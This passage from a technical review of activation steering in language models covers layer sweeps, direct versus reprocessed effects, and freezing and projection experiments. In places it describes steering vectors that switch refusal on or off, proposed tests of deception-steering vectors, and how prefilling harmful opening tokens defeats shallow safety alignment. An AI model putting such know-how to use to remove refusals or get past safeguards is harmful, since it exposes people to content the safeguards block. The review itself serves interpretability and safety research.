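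Qwen's scores dipped oddly at layers 23 and 24, where vectors scored only about 21%, well below the last layer, before recovering to 38% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues traced the loss to the normalisation at the entrance to layer 25, since a vector trained just after that step largely made up the difference. A sweep that sampled only a few late layers could include these two and be misleading about late steering in general.

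### The last layer

The last-layer vector in Qwen closed 51% of the gap to full fine-tuning when sampling, which is a lot for an intervention that can only bias which words the model outputs. Its cosine similarity with the unembedding row for "To" is 0.37, the highest for any token, and several of the next-highest tokens are variants such as ".To" and "-to". By comparison, two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Still, a cosine of 0.37 means the "To" direction accounts for only about 14% of the vector's squared length.

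Sinii and colleagues then measured how the vector changed next-token probabilities on 1,000 problems. The largest increases were again for "To", and almost all of them occurred at the first token of the answer. The operator adds the same vector at every position, but "To" is a plausible next word mostly at the start, where it can open a sentence such as "To solve this".

Starting the answer with "To" and letting the untrained model continue without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points with both sampling and greedy decoding, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the gain therefore came through the sampled-token route, in which the vector changes one token and the untrained model does better maths because its answer starts with that token.

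A vector that only makes certain words more likely can therefore change behaviour broadly. One opening word explains most of a ten-point improvement in maths, but a researcher who saw only the scores would have no reason to suspect this and could mistake the improvement for better reasoning.

Llama's last-layer vector is weaker and harder to interpret. Among the unembedding rows, it is closest to "final" (cosine 0.12) and "Step" (0.11), and it mainly raises the probability of "Step" at the first position. It closed only 20% of the gap with sampling and gained nothing with greedy decoding (21.6% against 21.5%), so its benefit may come from making sampling less random. Starting the untrained model's answer with "Step" helped under both kinds of decoding and beat the vector under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector does harm later in the answer because its effect can't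 be limited to the first token. Training again on a different set of problems also produced vectors that favoured "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama.

### One layer from the end

A vector at the penultimate layer passes through one more block, made of attention and an MLP, before the output stage. Sinii and colleagues took the trained vector and moved the point at which they added it:

- Before the block, as in training, so that attention and the MLP both receive it.
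- After attention but before the MLP.
- After the whole block, so that neither part receives it. This leaves only the direct effect.

In Qwen, the third variant scored about as well as the vector trained for the last layer. If its score was 29.4%, the direct effect accounts for about two thirds of the penultimate vector's gain in Qwen. The same estimate for Llama is a little over a third. Adding the vector between attention and the MLP kept over half of the gain in Qwen, probably well over half given the two-thirds estimate, and about 70% in Llama.

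Attention accounted for the rest of the gain, but in an unusual way. In Qwen, adding the vector to the queries or keys of any single head changed little, while adding it to the values of one head, head 1, recovered the full score. A head averages the values it reads, using weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. If every position contains the same added vector, then, leaving aside the normalisation before attention,

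$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,W_O W_V (h_j + \alpha v) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,W_O W_V h_j + \alpha\,W_O W_V v,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The extra term is the same for every prompt, whatever the head attends to. This counts as part of the reprocessed effect, because a later component produced it, but until the MLP reads it, it is just another fixed vector in the stream.

Because the head contributes only a fixed vector, a vector trained directly after attention can make the same contribution. In Qwen, a vector trained there scored 38.8%, compared with 36.9% for the ordinary penultimate vector. In Llama, the scores were 19.9% and 20.1%, respectively. No single head in Llama explained the rest of the gain, so several may contribute together.

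The MLP can make the vector's effect depend on context, because its neurons respond differently in different sentences. In Qwen, the probability changes still look like preferences for certain words, but they involve more words and appear in more places. The vector raises the probability of "To" at the start, shifts probability from words about finishing ("solution") to words about working ("calculations"), and makes the model more likely to start a new line or a comment in Python code. Sinii and colleagues suggest that some of these choices make the model less likely to end its answer too soon.

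### What happens to an early vector on its way up

Vectors injected at very different layers gave similar scores, so an early vector might turn into the later layer's vector by the time it reaches that layer. Sinii and colleagues tested this by subtracting the unsteered state from the steered one at every layer above the injection. If the later layers didn't respond to the injection, the difference would be $\alpha v$ for every token at every depth.

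For each token they measured the cosine between its difference and the average difference over the dataset. For Qwen's layer 0 vector, the cosine fell from 0.96 one layer later to 0.31 at layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the final state. The later layers evidently add a lot, and what they add differs from token to token. In Llama, the differences often varied most between tokens in the middle layers and became more alike in the second half of the network.

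Sinii and colleagues also compared the shifts with the vectors trained at the layers in between. The shift from Qwen's layer 10 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the vector trained at layer 11, 0.21 with the one at layer 15 and 0.09 with the one at layer 19, so an early vector doesn't become a copy of the later ones. Because perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behaviour, they also trained additional vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original. Each new vector performed worse than the one before. They take this as evidence that vectors at different layers rely on different learned mechanisms.

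At the final state, however, the average shifts caused by vectors at different layers are similar. In Qwen, the shifts from layers 0 to 26 all had cosines of at least 0.75 with one another and formed two clusters, one up to layer 17 and one after it. The shift from the last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with the others.

The average shift at the final state is a fixed vector, so it is the part of the early vectors' effect that a last-layer vector could copy. Reinforcement learning at the last layer instead found the "To" vector, which scored lower than most of the vectors from earlier layers. Most likely the average shift is not enough by itself and the early vectors' advantage comes from the part that varies with context, though training might also have found a poorer solution. Adding the average shift at the last layer would settle this, since any gain would come from a pure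 word bias.

All-layer vectors also worked to some extent in related models of the same size. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, and the same transfer in Llama 3.1 8B gave 74%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse, but that model gained only about three points from its own vectors, so its percentages are unstable. Like the transfers that Lee and colleagues reported, these results are compatible with either direct or reprocessed effects.

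### Early vectors that end as word biases

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, train a vector of fixed length at an early layer to change the activations at a chosen later layer as much as possible, without specifying any behaviour. Because the length is fixed, training favours vectors that the intervening layers reprocess into a large change. Sinii and colleagues cite this work among studies whose vectors bring out latent behaviours such as step-by-step reasoning. Early vectors can therefore have large and coherent effects through later layers, but the objective selects for such effects, so the result is weak evidence about a typical early vector.

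Even when later layers respond strongly to a vector, the result can be a preference for certain words. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that make a model do a task without examples, as function vectors do. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors trained at layer 16 scored 83% on seven tasks, against 37% for function vectors added at the same layer. The trained vectors also worked, though less well, at late layers, where vectors extracted from examples fail almost completely. The sharp depth limit for extracted task vectors is therefore partly due to how they are extracted.

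Yang and colleagues then followed vectors from layer 8 and from layer 24 for one task, deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The layer 24 vector immediately moved the state towards the unembedding rows of the two labels, and its word list contained words related to the task. The layer 8 vector moved the state towards those rows only gradually, over several layers, and its word list contained unrelated tokens.

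To describe what the layers in between do, they fitted a matrix for each injection layer to predict the shift in the final state from the vector. They then split each matrix into a rotation and a stretch. Applying only the rotation to the early vectors changed their word lists to words related to the task. The rotation became smaller at later injection layers, where the vectors changed mostly in length.

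A single matrix for all prompts predicts the same shift for every prompt, as a logit bias does. To test this description, Yang and colleagues used the matrix to build a replacement vector that should raise the logits of "positive" and "negative" together. At most layers it worked about as well as the trained vector. Because the replacement favours both labels, it can't identify the right one. It most likely makes the model answer with one of the two, and the model's processing of the review determines which. Later layers can thus turn an early vector into a bias toward certain words, even when the vector's own word list is unreadable.

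That account suits classification tasks with a few fixed labels, but not tasks such as naming capitals or opposites, where the answer changes with the prompt. Yang and colleagues also argue that a task vector's direction depends mostly on its label words. Their evidence is that a vector trained on SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46% on RTE and almost nothing on five other tasks. But RTE poses the same kind of question as SNLI and uses the same labels, so either similarity could explain the transfer.

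### Layer sweeps with extracted vectors

Most published layer sweeps use difference-of-means vectors and two-option questions about behaviours such as flattery, refusal and the wish to avoid being shut down. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* established this approach in 2023. It adds each layer's vector with multipliers of 1 and −1 and, on 50 new questions, measures the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) repeated the sweep on Llama 3. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) scanned every layer of four models for seven behaviours, then tried nine strengths on each of the nine layers around the best one.

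| Study | Model | Best layer | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 of 32 | 0.42 |
| | Llama 2 13B Chat | usually 14 or 15 of 40 | 0.36–0.38 |
| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 15 of 32 | 0.48 |
| | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 29 of 80 | 0.37 |
| Raj | Llama 2 7B Chat | 11–13 of 32 | 0.35–0.42 |
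| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12–16 of 32 | 0.39–0.52 |
| | Mistral 7B Instruct | 13–15 of 32 | 0.42–0.48 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 17–19 of 28 | 0.63–0.70 |

The Llama and Mistral results agree closely across three years and several model versions. Qwen2.5 is the outlier, with its best layers about two thirds of the way up, so a rule such as "steer just below the middle" doesn't hold for every model family.

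The question format explains part of this pattern. The letter of the matching answer varies between questions, so a constant push towards one letter roughly averages out. A vector can raise the average score substantially only if later layers connect it to the content of the two options. A last-layer vector therefore scores near zero in two-option sweeps, whatever its effect on ordinary prose. These sweeps can locate the layers where reprocessing is strongest, but they aren't evidence that late vectors fail to change behaviour.

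Differences in relative strength also complicate comparisons between depths. The residual stream's norm grows with depth, so a vector of fixed length is relatively stronger at early layers and weaker at late ones. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* uses the same multiplier at every layer and names this as a limitation that could skew the choice of best layer. The same problem affects an experiment in which the researchers took the vector from layer 13 of the 7B model and added it at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers, and its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that the model has already used the relevant information by then, so the edit comes too late. The decline in relative strength could contribute, but it is gradual and unlikely to produce a sudden drop by itself.

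Raj measured the length of the residual stream at each layer, which allows a fairer comparison. In one experiment, Raj added vectors at seven depths, always at 20% of the stream's typical length there, and recorded how much steering one behaviour changed the answers to questions about another. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. These are side effects rather than the intended effect, but differences in relative strength can't explain the peak near the middle. Raj's main scan is less well controlled, because its first pass used a single strength per layer and could have missed a distant layer that needed a stronger vector.

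Usable multipliers also differ between model families. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* used values from 1 to 4 for Llama models, which often broke down at the higher values, and from 25 to 100 for Gemma models, which stayed stable. *Steering Speech-Language Models* (2026) found its best layers between 10 and 16 and needed smaller multipliers at deeper layers. It attributes this to the vector passing through fewer normalisation steps, but that explanation doesn't fit a model whose layers normalise their own input without normalising the residual stream itself. A simpler possibility is that vectors extracted from deeper layers are already longer before scaling.

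Poor extraction also limits sweeps at early layers. In the Llama 2 study, the activations for the two kinds of answer separated only about a third of the way through the model. For refusal in the 7B model, the separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. Vectors extracted before that point have little to do with the behaviour, so they steer badly. The layer 13 vector worked well when the researchers added it at some earlier layers, so those layers can respond to a good vector.

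In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compute a difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless requests at every layer and choose the one that best controls refusal. They exclude candidates from the last fifth of the layers because such a direction may lie close to the unembedding rows of words that open a refusal, such as "I" in "I cannot". Removing it would then only keep the model from writing those words, and they wanted a higher-level feature. This is a sensible precaution, but it assumes the expected pattern, that late directions work through words, so the layers they chose can't count as evidence for it.

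### Why depth matters

In the first-order algebra, a vector with one layer above it produces a direct term and one response. With three layers above it, there are seven chains of responses, and with ten there are 1,023. These counts don't measure the size of each term, but they show how quickly the possibilities for reprocessing shrink near the top. Sinii and colleagues' measurements in Qwen fit this, since the later the vector enters, the closer its whole effect comes to a fixed addition at the output. The cosine between the shift in a single token's final state and the average shift is 0.57 when the vector enters at layer 0, 0.71 at layer 14, and 0.92 at the penultimate layer.

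The states also change with depth. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose four overlapping stages of inference, based partly on the effects of deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring ones. The first layers combine tokens with their neighbours, the next build up features of the text, later ones convert those features into candidates for the next token, and the last ones sharpen the prediction by removing what is no longer needed. A vector added before the third stage can act as a feature for the layers that make predictions, while one added after it joins a state already arranged by output words. The rotation that Yang and colleagues found is consistent with this, since only the early vectors needed turning towards the labels. So are the bands that Gurnee and colleagues found with the Jacobian lens, in which the readings switch to the next token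 near the top.

Depth also limits how far a vector can spread through the text, because a vector added at a later layer has fewer attention layers left to carry it to other positions. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) steered LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images. They added vectors only at the positions that hold the image, so the vectors had no direct effect on the reply. The vectors came from 50 random pairs of image classes and were meant to make the model describe an object of one class when it saw the other. Steering worked best at early layers and weakened with depth.

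Rajaram and colleagues suspected that the later layers no longer use the image positions, so they set the states at those positions to zero, one layer at a time. In early layers this ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it barely affected their coherence. Coherence is an imperfect test, because a fluent description of the wrong image would still score well, but the result agrees with the steering results. Vectors made from the unembedding rows of the class names did no better than random ones. The steered descriptions also depended on the original image, which a fixed bias towards the target word couldn't explain. For example, when a farm scene with hay bales was steered towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, still outdoors.

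Experiments on text and speech give similar evidence. Yang and colleagues added a trained vector at the fourth prompt token instead of the last, so only attention could carry its effect to the answer. They still got 78%, compared with 2–3% for extracted vectors. Most of the attention heads that mattered for their vectors were just above the injection layer, with a second group near the end of the network. In the speech study, steering the audio positions as well as the text positions improved transcription by 44% on one dataset and 19% on another.

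### Where the pattern fails

Billa found that vectors pushing towards one factual answer, at their natural length, steer the model only when added at late layers. The effect isn't confined to Gemma. In OLMo 2 1B Instruct, an open model with 16 layers, Billa made the prompt "The capital of England is" continue with "Paris" by steering at layer 13, while steering at layer 8 had no effect.

Injecting a vector earlier also leaves more layers that can work against it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which looks for models that resist steering, used SAE features from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B but got cleaner examples of resistance and higher quality when it added them at layer 33 of 80. Its explanation is that an earlier addition leaves more computation to process the vector "and potentially correct the perturbation". The researchers acknowledge that they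 picked the layer after seeing the outcomes. Still, a reprocessed effect can oppose the direct one, as it did in the worked example.

The trained vectors are the largest exception to the idea that early and middle layers offer a special kind of control. In Qwen, a vector added at layer 0, where the state is little more than the token's embedding, came within five points of the best layer. Training produced a vector that later layers could use. The idea does hold in the last layers, where little of the network remains to process the vector, but Yang and colleagues' sentiment vectors show that adding a vector early does not guarantee an abstract effect.

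## Experiments that block one of the two paths

Changing the injection layer changes both how many layers process a vector and the state that the vector is added to. Researchers can separate the direct effect from the reprocessed one by keeping the injection layer fixed and blocking one path. The steered final state is $h_L + \alpha v + r$, so an experiment can remove $\alpha v$ to block the direct path or $r$ to block the reprocessed path. Researchers can also edit the vector before injection so that it no longer directly promotes chosen words.

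### Freezing the later layers

Freezing removes $r$. The researcher runs the model twice on the same text:

1. Run it without the vector, and store what every attention and MLP part above the injection layer adds to the stream at every position.
2. Run it with the vector, and replace each of those additions with the stored one.

If the outputs of the layers after the steering point are held at their unsteered values, the final state is $h_L + \alpha v$, and any change in the logits is the direct effect. Adding $\alpha v$ to the unsteered state after the last layer, just before the final normalisation, gives the same result with less computation.

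For generated text, the two runs have to alternate at every token, with the unsteered run taking the steered run's output so far as its input. Steering can therefore still affect later tokens through the tokens already sampled.

Some experiments freeze only one kind of component. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which tests whether a model can detect a steering vector in its own activations, set attention outputs to their unsteered values over a growing range of layers. Freezing layers 29 and 30 reduced detection, but eliminating it required freezing all layers from 29 to 41. The logit lens showed that the vector suppressed the detection signal at the injection layer, but the signal had risen above its unsteered level by layer 34. The direct effect apparently worked against reporting detection, and the later layers produced the report. The MLPs could still respond to the vector, so the effect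 that remained after freezing attention was more than the direct effect.

### Subtracting the vector before the output

To remove $\alpha v$ instead, the researcher steers as usual and lets all later layers respond. The researcher then subtracts $\alpha v$ from the final state at each steered position, before the final normalisation. This leaves $h_L + r$, so the logits reflect only the reprocessed effect of steering.

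Subtracting the vector at an earlier layer removes it from the input to all the layers above, so any remaining effect must come from what the layers in between have already written. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* did this with seven function vectors in each of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Much of the task-specific effect first survived when the subtraction was at blocks 22–24 of 28 in Qwen and 18–25 of 32 in Llama.

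Subtracting the vector at any layer removes its direct effect. Steering still worked when the vector was subtracted at late blocks, so much of the result didn't need the direct effect. Steering failed when the vector was subtracted at earlier blocks, so the first few layers' response was not enough, and the layers in between had to keep receiving the vector. The surviving effect may include some general disturbance, since comparison vectors also began to affect the answers, at blocks 9–15 in Qwen and 8–10 in Llama.

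### Why the two results need not add up

In the final state, $\alpha v$ and $r$ add exactly. The logits come after the final normalisation, however, and each run has its own divisor. Write $\sigma_d$ for the divisor in the freezing run, $\sigma_r$ for the one in the subtraction run and $\sigma'$ for the one in ordinary steering. The logits in the three runs are

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_d}(z + \alpha W v), \qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_r}(z + W r), \qquad \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}(z + \alpha W v + W r).$$

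Suppose the unsteered model scores "Sorry" 4 logits above "Sure", and the direct effect adds 2 to that gap. If $\alpha v$ is as long as the final state and perpendicular to it, the state in the freezing run is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. Normalization then divides the gap by $\sqrt{2}$, giving $6/\sqrt{2} = 4.24$, so the measured rise is 0.24 instead of 2. Reusing the unsteered divisor in every run makes the changes add up again, but the logits then differ from those the steered model would produce.

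Discrepancies are larger when the experiments score behaviour instead of logits. Suppose the two words start with equal logits and the model refuses once "Sorry" leads by 3. If each path adds 2 to the lead, the model refuses only when both paths are active, so each experiment measures no effect from its path. If each path adds 4, either path alone is enough for refusal, so each experiment measures the full effect. When the model generates text, steering also affects later logits through the tokens already sampled. The cleanest measurement therefore compares logits on identical text and is reported with the divisor used.

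The two paths can also cancel, leaving no total effect to divide between them. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a trained classifier's weights as a steering vector at a single layer didn't change the model's behaviour. Classifiers for later layers detected the edit at first but lost it within a few layers. Steering a range of layers carried the edit through to the output. *Stories in Space* suggests that the model repairs itself. If so, a freezing run would show an effect that ordinary steering does not. But each layer's classifier measures its own direction, so the vector could still be in the stream along a direction that the later classifiers don't measure.

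### Removing chosen words from the vector

Projection leaves the later layers alone and edits the vector. The researcher chooses a set of tokens $T$ and collects their rows of $W$, the unembedding matrix with the final normalisation folded in, into a smaller matrix $W_T$. The edited vector is

$$v_\perp = v - W_T^{+} W_T\, v,$$

where $W_T^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_T$. For a single token with row $w$, this reduces to

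$$v_\perp = v - \frac{w \cdot v}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

Since $W_T v_\perp = 0$, the edited vector has no direct effect on the logits of the chosen tokens, apart from the common rescaling. Gupta proves that $v_\perp$ is the closest vector to $v$ with this property. The researcher injects $v_\perp$ in place of $v$ and measures how much of the steering effect remains.

Removing the direct effect on every token would remove the whole vector. The product $W_U v$ is a sum of the columns of $W_U$, weighted by the entries of $v$. If $W_U$ has full column rank, its columns are linearly independent, so the sum is zero only when $v$ is zero. Llama 2 7B has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 entries in its residual stream, and Gupta argues that a matrix of that shape has full column rank in practice. Every nonzero vector therefore changes some token's score, so a projection test has to be defined for a specific set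 of tokens.

The one exception is a small push along the final state itself, which normalisation undoes. That direction differs from prompt to prompt, so no fixed steering vector can use it. Full rank also allows directions that change every logit only slightly, so a vector's direct effect on the logits can be close to zero without being exactly zero.

Projecting a token's unembedding row out of a steering vector removes the vector's direct effect on that token's logit, but later layers can still change the logit in response to the vector. For example, a toy model without normalisation has three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Unfortunately", whose logits are the three entries of the final state. The steering vector is $(1, 0, 1)$, and one later neuron adds $(2, 0, 0)$ times the third entry whenever that entry is positive. From a state of zeros, steering gives $(3, 0, 1)$. Projecting out the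 row for "Sorry" turns the vector into $(0, 0, 1)$, which has no direct effect on "Sorry", but the neuron still responds to the third entry and the final state is $(2, 0, 1)$.

Later layers have restored two thirds of the rise in the "Sorry" logit. This part is reprocessed, because a later neuron computed it and the edited vector itself added nothing to that logit. The "Unfortunately" logit also rises by 1, and that rise is direct because the word wasn't in $T$. Counting refusals in this experiment would therefore mix direct and reprocessed effects.

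To stop the words from returning, a researcher would have to repeat the projection at the layers above the injection layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does this for a behavioural direction, on the grounds that later layers can write a removed component back. It took a direction from layer 40 and removed it from the stream at all 80 layers. Responses classed as derailed fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other, and removing a random direction made no significant difference. Doing the same with the rows for "Sorry" and "cannot" would block both paths to those words. It would also prevent the unsteered model from scoring them normally, so it couldn't measure either path's share of the effect.

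### Gupta's test for deception vectors

Gupta's manuscript of June 2026 applies projection to vectors that make a model more or less deceptive. It is an unreviewed proposal. The chosen tokens would include words such as "lie", "trick", "true" and "honest". If $\beta(v)$ is the model's score on a deception benchmark under steering with $v$, and $\beta(0)$ its score without steering, the preserved share is

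$$\rho = \frac{\beta(v_\perp) - \beta(0)}{\beta(v) - \beta(0)}.$$

If the vector works only by favouring the listed words, $\rho$ should be close to zero. If most of its effect comes through later layers, Gupta predicts a value between 0.5 and 1 that stays about the same when the list changes. The manuscript suggests compiling lists by hand, from word statistics in honest and deceptive text, and from a trained classifier, then reporting how much $\rho$ varies across the lists. It also describes a narrower version that removes only one direction, the average row of the honest words minus the average row of the deceptive ones.

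A high $\rho$ could mean that the list missed some words, as Gupta acknowledges. A low $\rho$ doesn't establish a word bias, because the removed component affected the later layers as well as pushing directly on the logits. Gupta's algebra includes a term for the later layers' response. This term may be large, since Gurnee and colleagues found that an MLP in Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds much more strongly to word-like directions than to random ones.

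Gupta also expects $\rho$ to stay constant as steering strength increases. That is reasonable for small changes in logits, but benchmark scores level off. If the full vector already produces an honest answer to every question, a vector with half its effect on the logits might do so too, and $\rho$ would then be 1. Comparing logits on fixed text, which Gupta offers as a second measure, avoids this problem.

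Any projection also shortens the vector, so the test needs a control that projects out the same number of randomly chosen token rows. Projecting out 100 token rows in a 4,096-dimensional stream would remove about 2.4% of a random vector's squared length. If projecting out the honesty words removes 20% of a deception vector's squared length, the vector is unusually aligned with those words, regardless of $\rho$.

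This manuscript and *Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026), a near-identical one from the same month, both leave the experiments to a separate plan, and no results appear to have been published by October 2026. Gupta credits Hugh van Deventer with proposing a related test for sentiment vectors in Gemma 2 9B, in a project posted on GitHub in 2024.

### Refusal with parts of the network blocked

Cheng and colleagues first identified the connections between components that carry refusal steering in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Standard methods compare two prompts at a single output token. Cheng and colleagues adapted these methods to whole replies by having the model read the same text with and without the vector. Wherever the two conditions favoured different next tokens, they took the difference between those tokens' logits and estimated how much of it each connection carried. To do this, they multiplied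 the change in the sending component's output by the gradient of the logit difference at the receiving component, averaged over ten increasing steering strengths. They scored each connection by averaging these estimates over all positions and replies.

To check the estimates, Cheng and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring connections and set the others to their unsteered values. Keeping 8% to 11% of the connections above the injection layer preserved 85% of the steering effect on the logit gap, while keeping only the remaining connections preserved almost none. In Gemma and Llama, vectors they trained with two other methods used largely the same connections as the difference-of-means vector, although the cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

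They then blocked one kind of influence at a time while the models wrote full replies to 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests. Steering was meant to make the models refuse the harmless requests when the vector was added and comply with the harmful ones when it was subtracted. Without blocking, steering changed the success rate by 79 to 99 percentage points.

| What Cheng and colleagues blocked | Average loss in success rate | Range over six tests |
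|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention weights | 8.83 points | 3–15 |
| All changes in attention values | 64 points | 47–96 |
| The vector's own contribution to attention values | 47 points | 17–86 |
| The vector's own contribution to MLP inputs | 45.17 points | 23–76 |

Freezing attention weights causes only a small loss, so the vector mostly leaves the heads reading from the same positions. The 8.83% loss is an average in percentage points, about a tenth of the steering effect. Much more of the effect comes from changing what the heads copy. A head writes a transformed copy of the added vector in every context, which Cheng and colleagues call the "steering value vector". Sinii and colleagues found a similar one at a single head in Qwen2.5-Math.

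These transformed vectors can be readable when the original is not. The logit lens gives "istan", "nowhere" and "Raymond" among the top tokens of Llama's difference-of-means vector. After one head in layer 15 transforms the vector, the top tokens include "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot". In Gemma, the top tokens of a trained vector change from "disambiguazione" and "httphttps" to "prohibition" and "forbidding" after a head in layer 16 transforms it. Later layers turn an unreadable vector into one that promotes particular words, as they did with the early task vectors of Yang and colleagues.

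The word lists are weaker evidence than the blocking results. Cheng and colleagues show selected tokens from selected heads, and some of the complete lists are mixed. One Llama head's list includes "warning" and "alarming" alongside "Reading", "Wein" and "partners". A head might also write words of prohibition regardless of its input, so passing random vectors through the same heads would be a useful control. Some heads work against the steering, including one in Gemma's layer 17 that removes harm-related words and got a strongly negative score in the patching analysis.

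Cheng and colleagues show that refusal steering from the middle layers depends heavily on reprocessing, but they don't measure the direct share. They blocked the vector's influence on attention weights, attention values and MLP inputs separately, and the resulting losses overlap, so they can't be added together. Blocking all three at once would be the freezing experiment, since every later layer would keep its unsteered output. The large loss from freezing attention values suggests that the direct effect alone would produce few refusals, but it doesn't prove this, because the MLPs' remaining responses could have been opposing the direct effect.

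The counts of important connections don't show how much of the steering effect is direct either. In Gemma, 34 of the 100 strongest connections lead into the output stage, compared with about 8% in Llama and 14% in Qwen. But only one connection in each model goes directly from the steered state to the output stage. The other connections into the output stage start at later heads and MLPs, so they carry the last step of the reprocessed effect. Cheng and colleagues also tested only one concept and one layer per model, and left the role of the MLPs for later work.

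### The few measured shares

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure the direct share of a steering vector's effect, and none seems to do so for refusal, honesty or tone at a middle layer. Sinii and colleagues tested block-skipping variants only for vectors one layer from the end.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* includes the equivalent of a freezing run for two function vectors, one that makes Qwen2.5 7B put verbs into the past tense and one that makes Llama 3.1 8B translate English into Spanish. The researchers measured how much each vector raised the right answer over a wrong one, as a fraction of the rise produced by copying in the model's own states from a correctly prompted run.

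| | Qwen2.5 7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Vector added at its usual layer (7 in Qwen, 8 in Llama) | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Vector added only after the final block | −0.032 | 0.057 |

The direct effect is thus about −6% of the total in Qwen and 7% in Llama, and neither is distinguishable from zero. The researchers call this comparison inconclusive because rounding made the length of a separate control vector miss a preset tolerance by about one part in ten thousand. That flaw seems unlikely to matter for a vector added after the final block.

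The scoring is a bigger limitation. Each prompt's wrong answer was the right answer to another question in the same task, so a fixed push towards one word should roughly average out, as in the two-option sweeps. The result confirms that a function vector can't select the right Spanish word without later layers, but it doesn't measure any general push towards Spanish.

In a variant of projection from the same set of experiments, the researchers removed from each function vector the component that, to first order, determines its total effect on the gap between the two answers. Steering still worked almost as well, at 0.545 in Qwen and 0.796 in Llama. The original vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the model's states on correct and scrambled examples. At that size, the first-order split into $Wv$ and $WMv$ evidently gives little information about what steering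 does, although the same rounding caveat applies to this result.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a projection test on a model's choice of software tool. The prompt contains a list of available tools and a user's request, and it ends where the tool's name should begin. The steering vector is the average state on two or three requests for one tool minus the average for another. The researchers add it once, at the last prompt token.

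The main experiment steers at the last layer, where the whole effect is direct. This switched the call to the intended tool in 56–78% of 210 pairs across eight models. Steering there can change only the first token of the tool's name, and the rest of the call followed from that token. Four of the 15 tool names begin with "get", and the first token cannot distinguish among them, so at most 165 pairs could switch. The three best models switched 161 to 163. Some models also adjusted the arguments to suit the new tool, and they did much the same when the researchers supplied the tool's name without steering.

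In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector switched more tool calls than a direction built from the unembedding rows of the tool names. Near the last layer, this word-based direction did at least as well. The comparison doesn't isolate the two paths, because later layers can also reprocess the word-based direction. Wu and colleagues ran a more informative test, in which they removed the part of the steering vector aligned with the output weights. Most of the vector's effect in the middle layers remained. Tool names suit this test unusually well because the reply has to begin with one of a few known tokens and the model can't use synonyms instead.

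## Telling a word bias from a change of behaviour in generated text

Most steering studies leave every path inside the network open. They generate replies with and without the vector, and a person or another language model rates the replies for refusal, cheerfulness or another intended effect. These ratings can't distinguish a word bias from a change of behaviour, because a vector that only makes an opening word such as "Sorry" more likely can still produce a whole refusal when the model continues from that word.

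### What an opening phrase can do

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much of a refusal follows from its opening words. They gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no safety training, and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With only "I apologize", they fell to about 14%. The models themselves had not changed, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin with an apology and "I cannot" rarely go on to comply.

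Chat models seem to rely on the same shortcut. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues also compared the next-token probabilities of each chat model and its base model along the text of a harmful answer, and found the largest differences over the first few tokens. When they started a chat model's reply with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. A vector tested only on how often it makes a model refuse could therefore score well by changing the first few words.

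Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a new method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. Between positions 20 and 100 of unsafe replies, the new method suppressed unsafe tokens by an average of 9.0, compared with 3.3 for DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, but shows up mainly when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. A steering vector that makes a model stop halfway through a harmful answer could be acting on that signal or promoting a word such as "However".

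### Steering at the output stage alone

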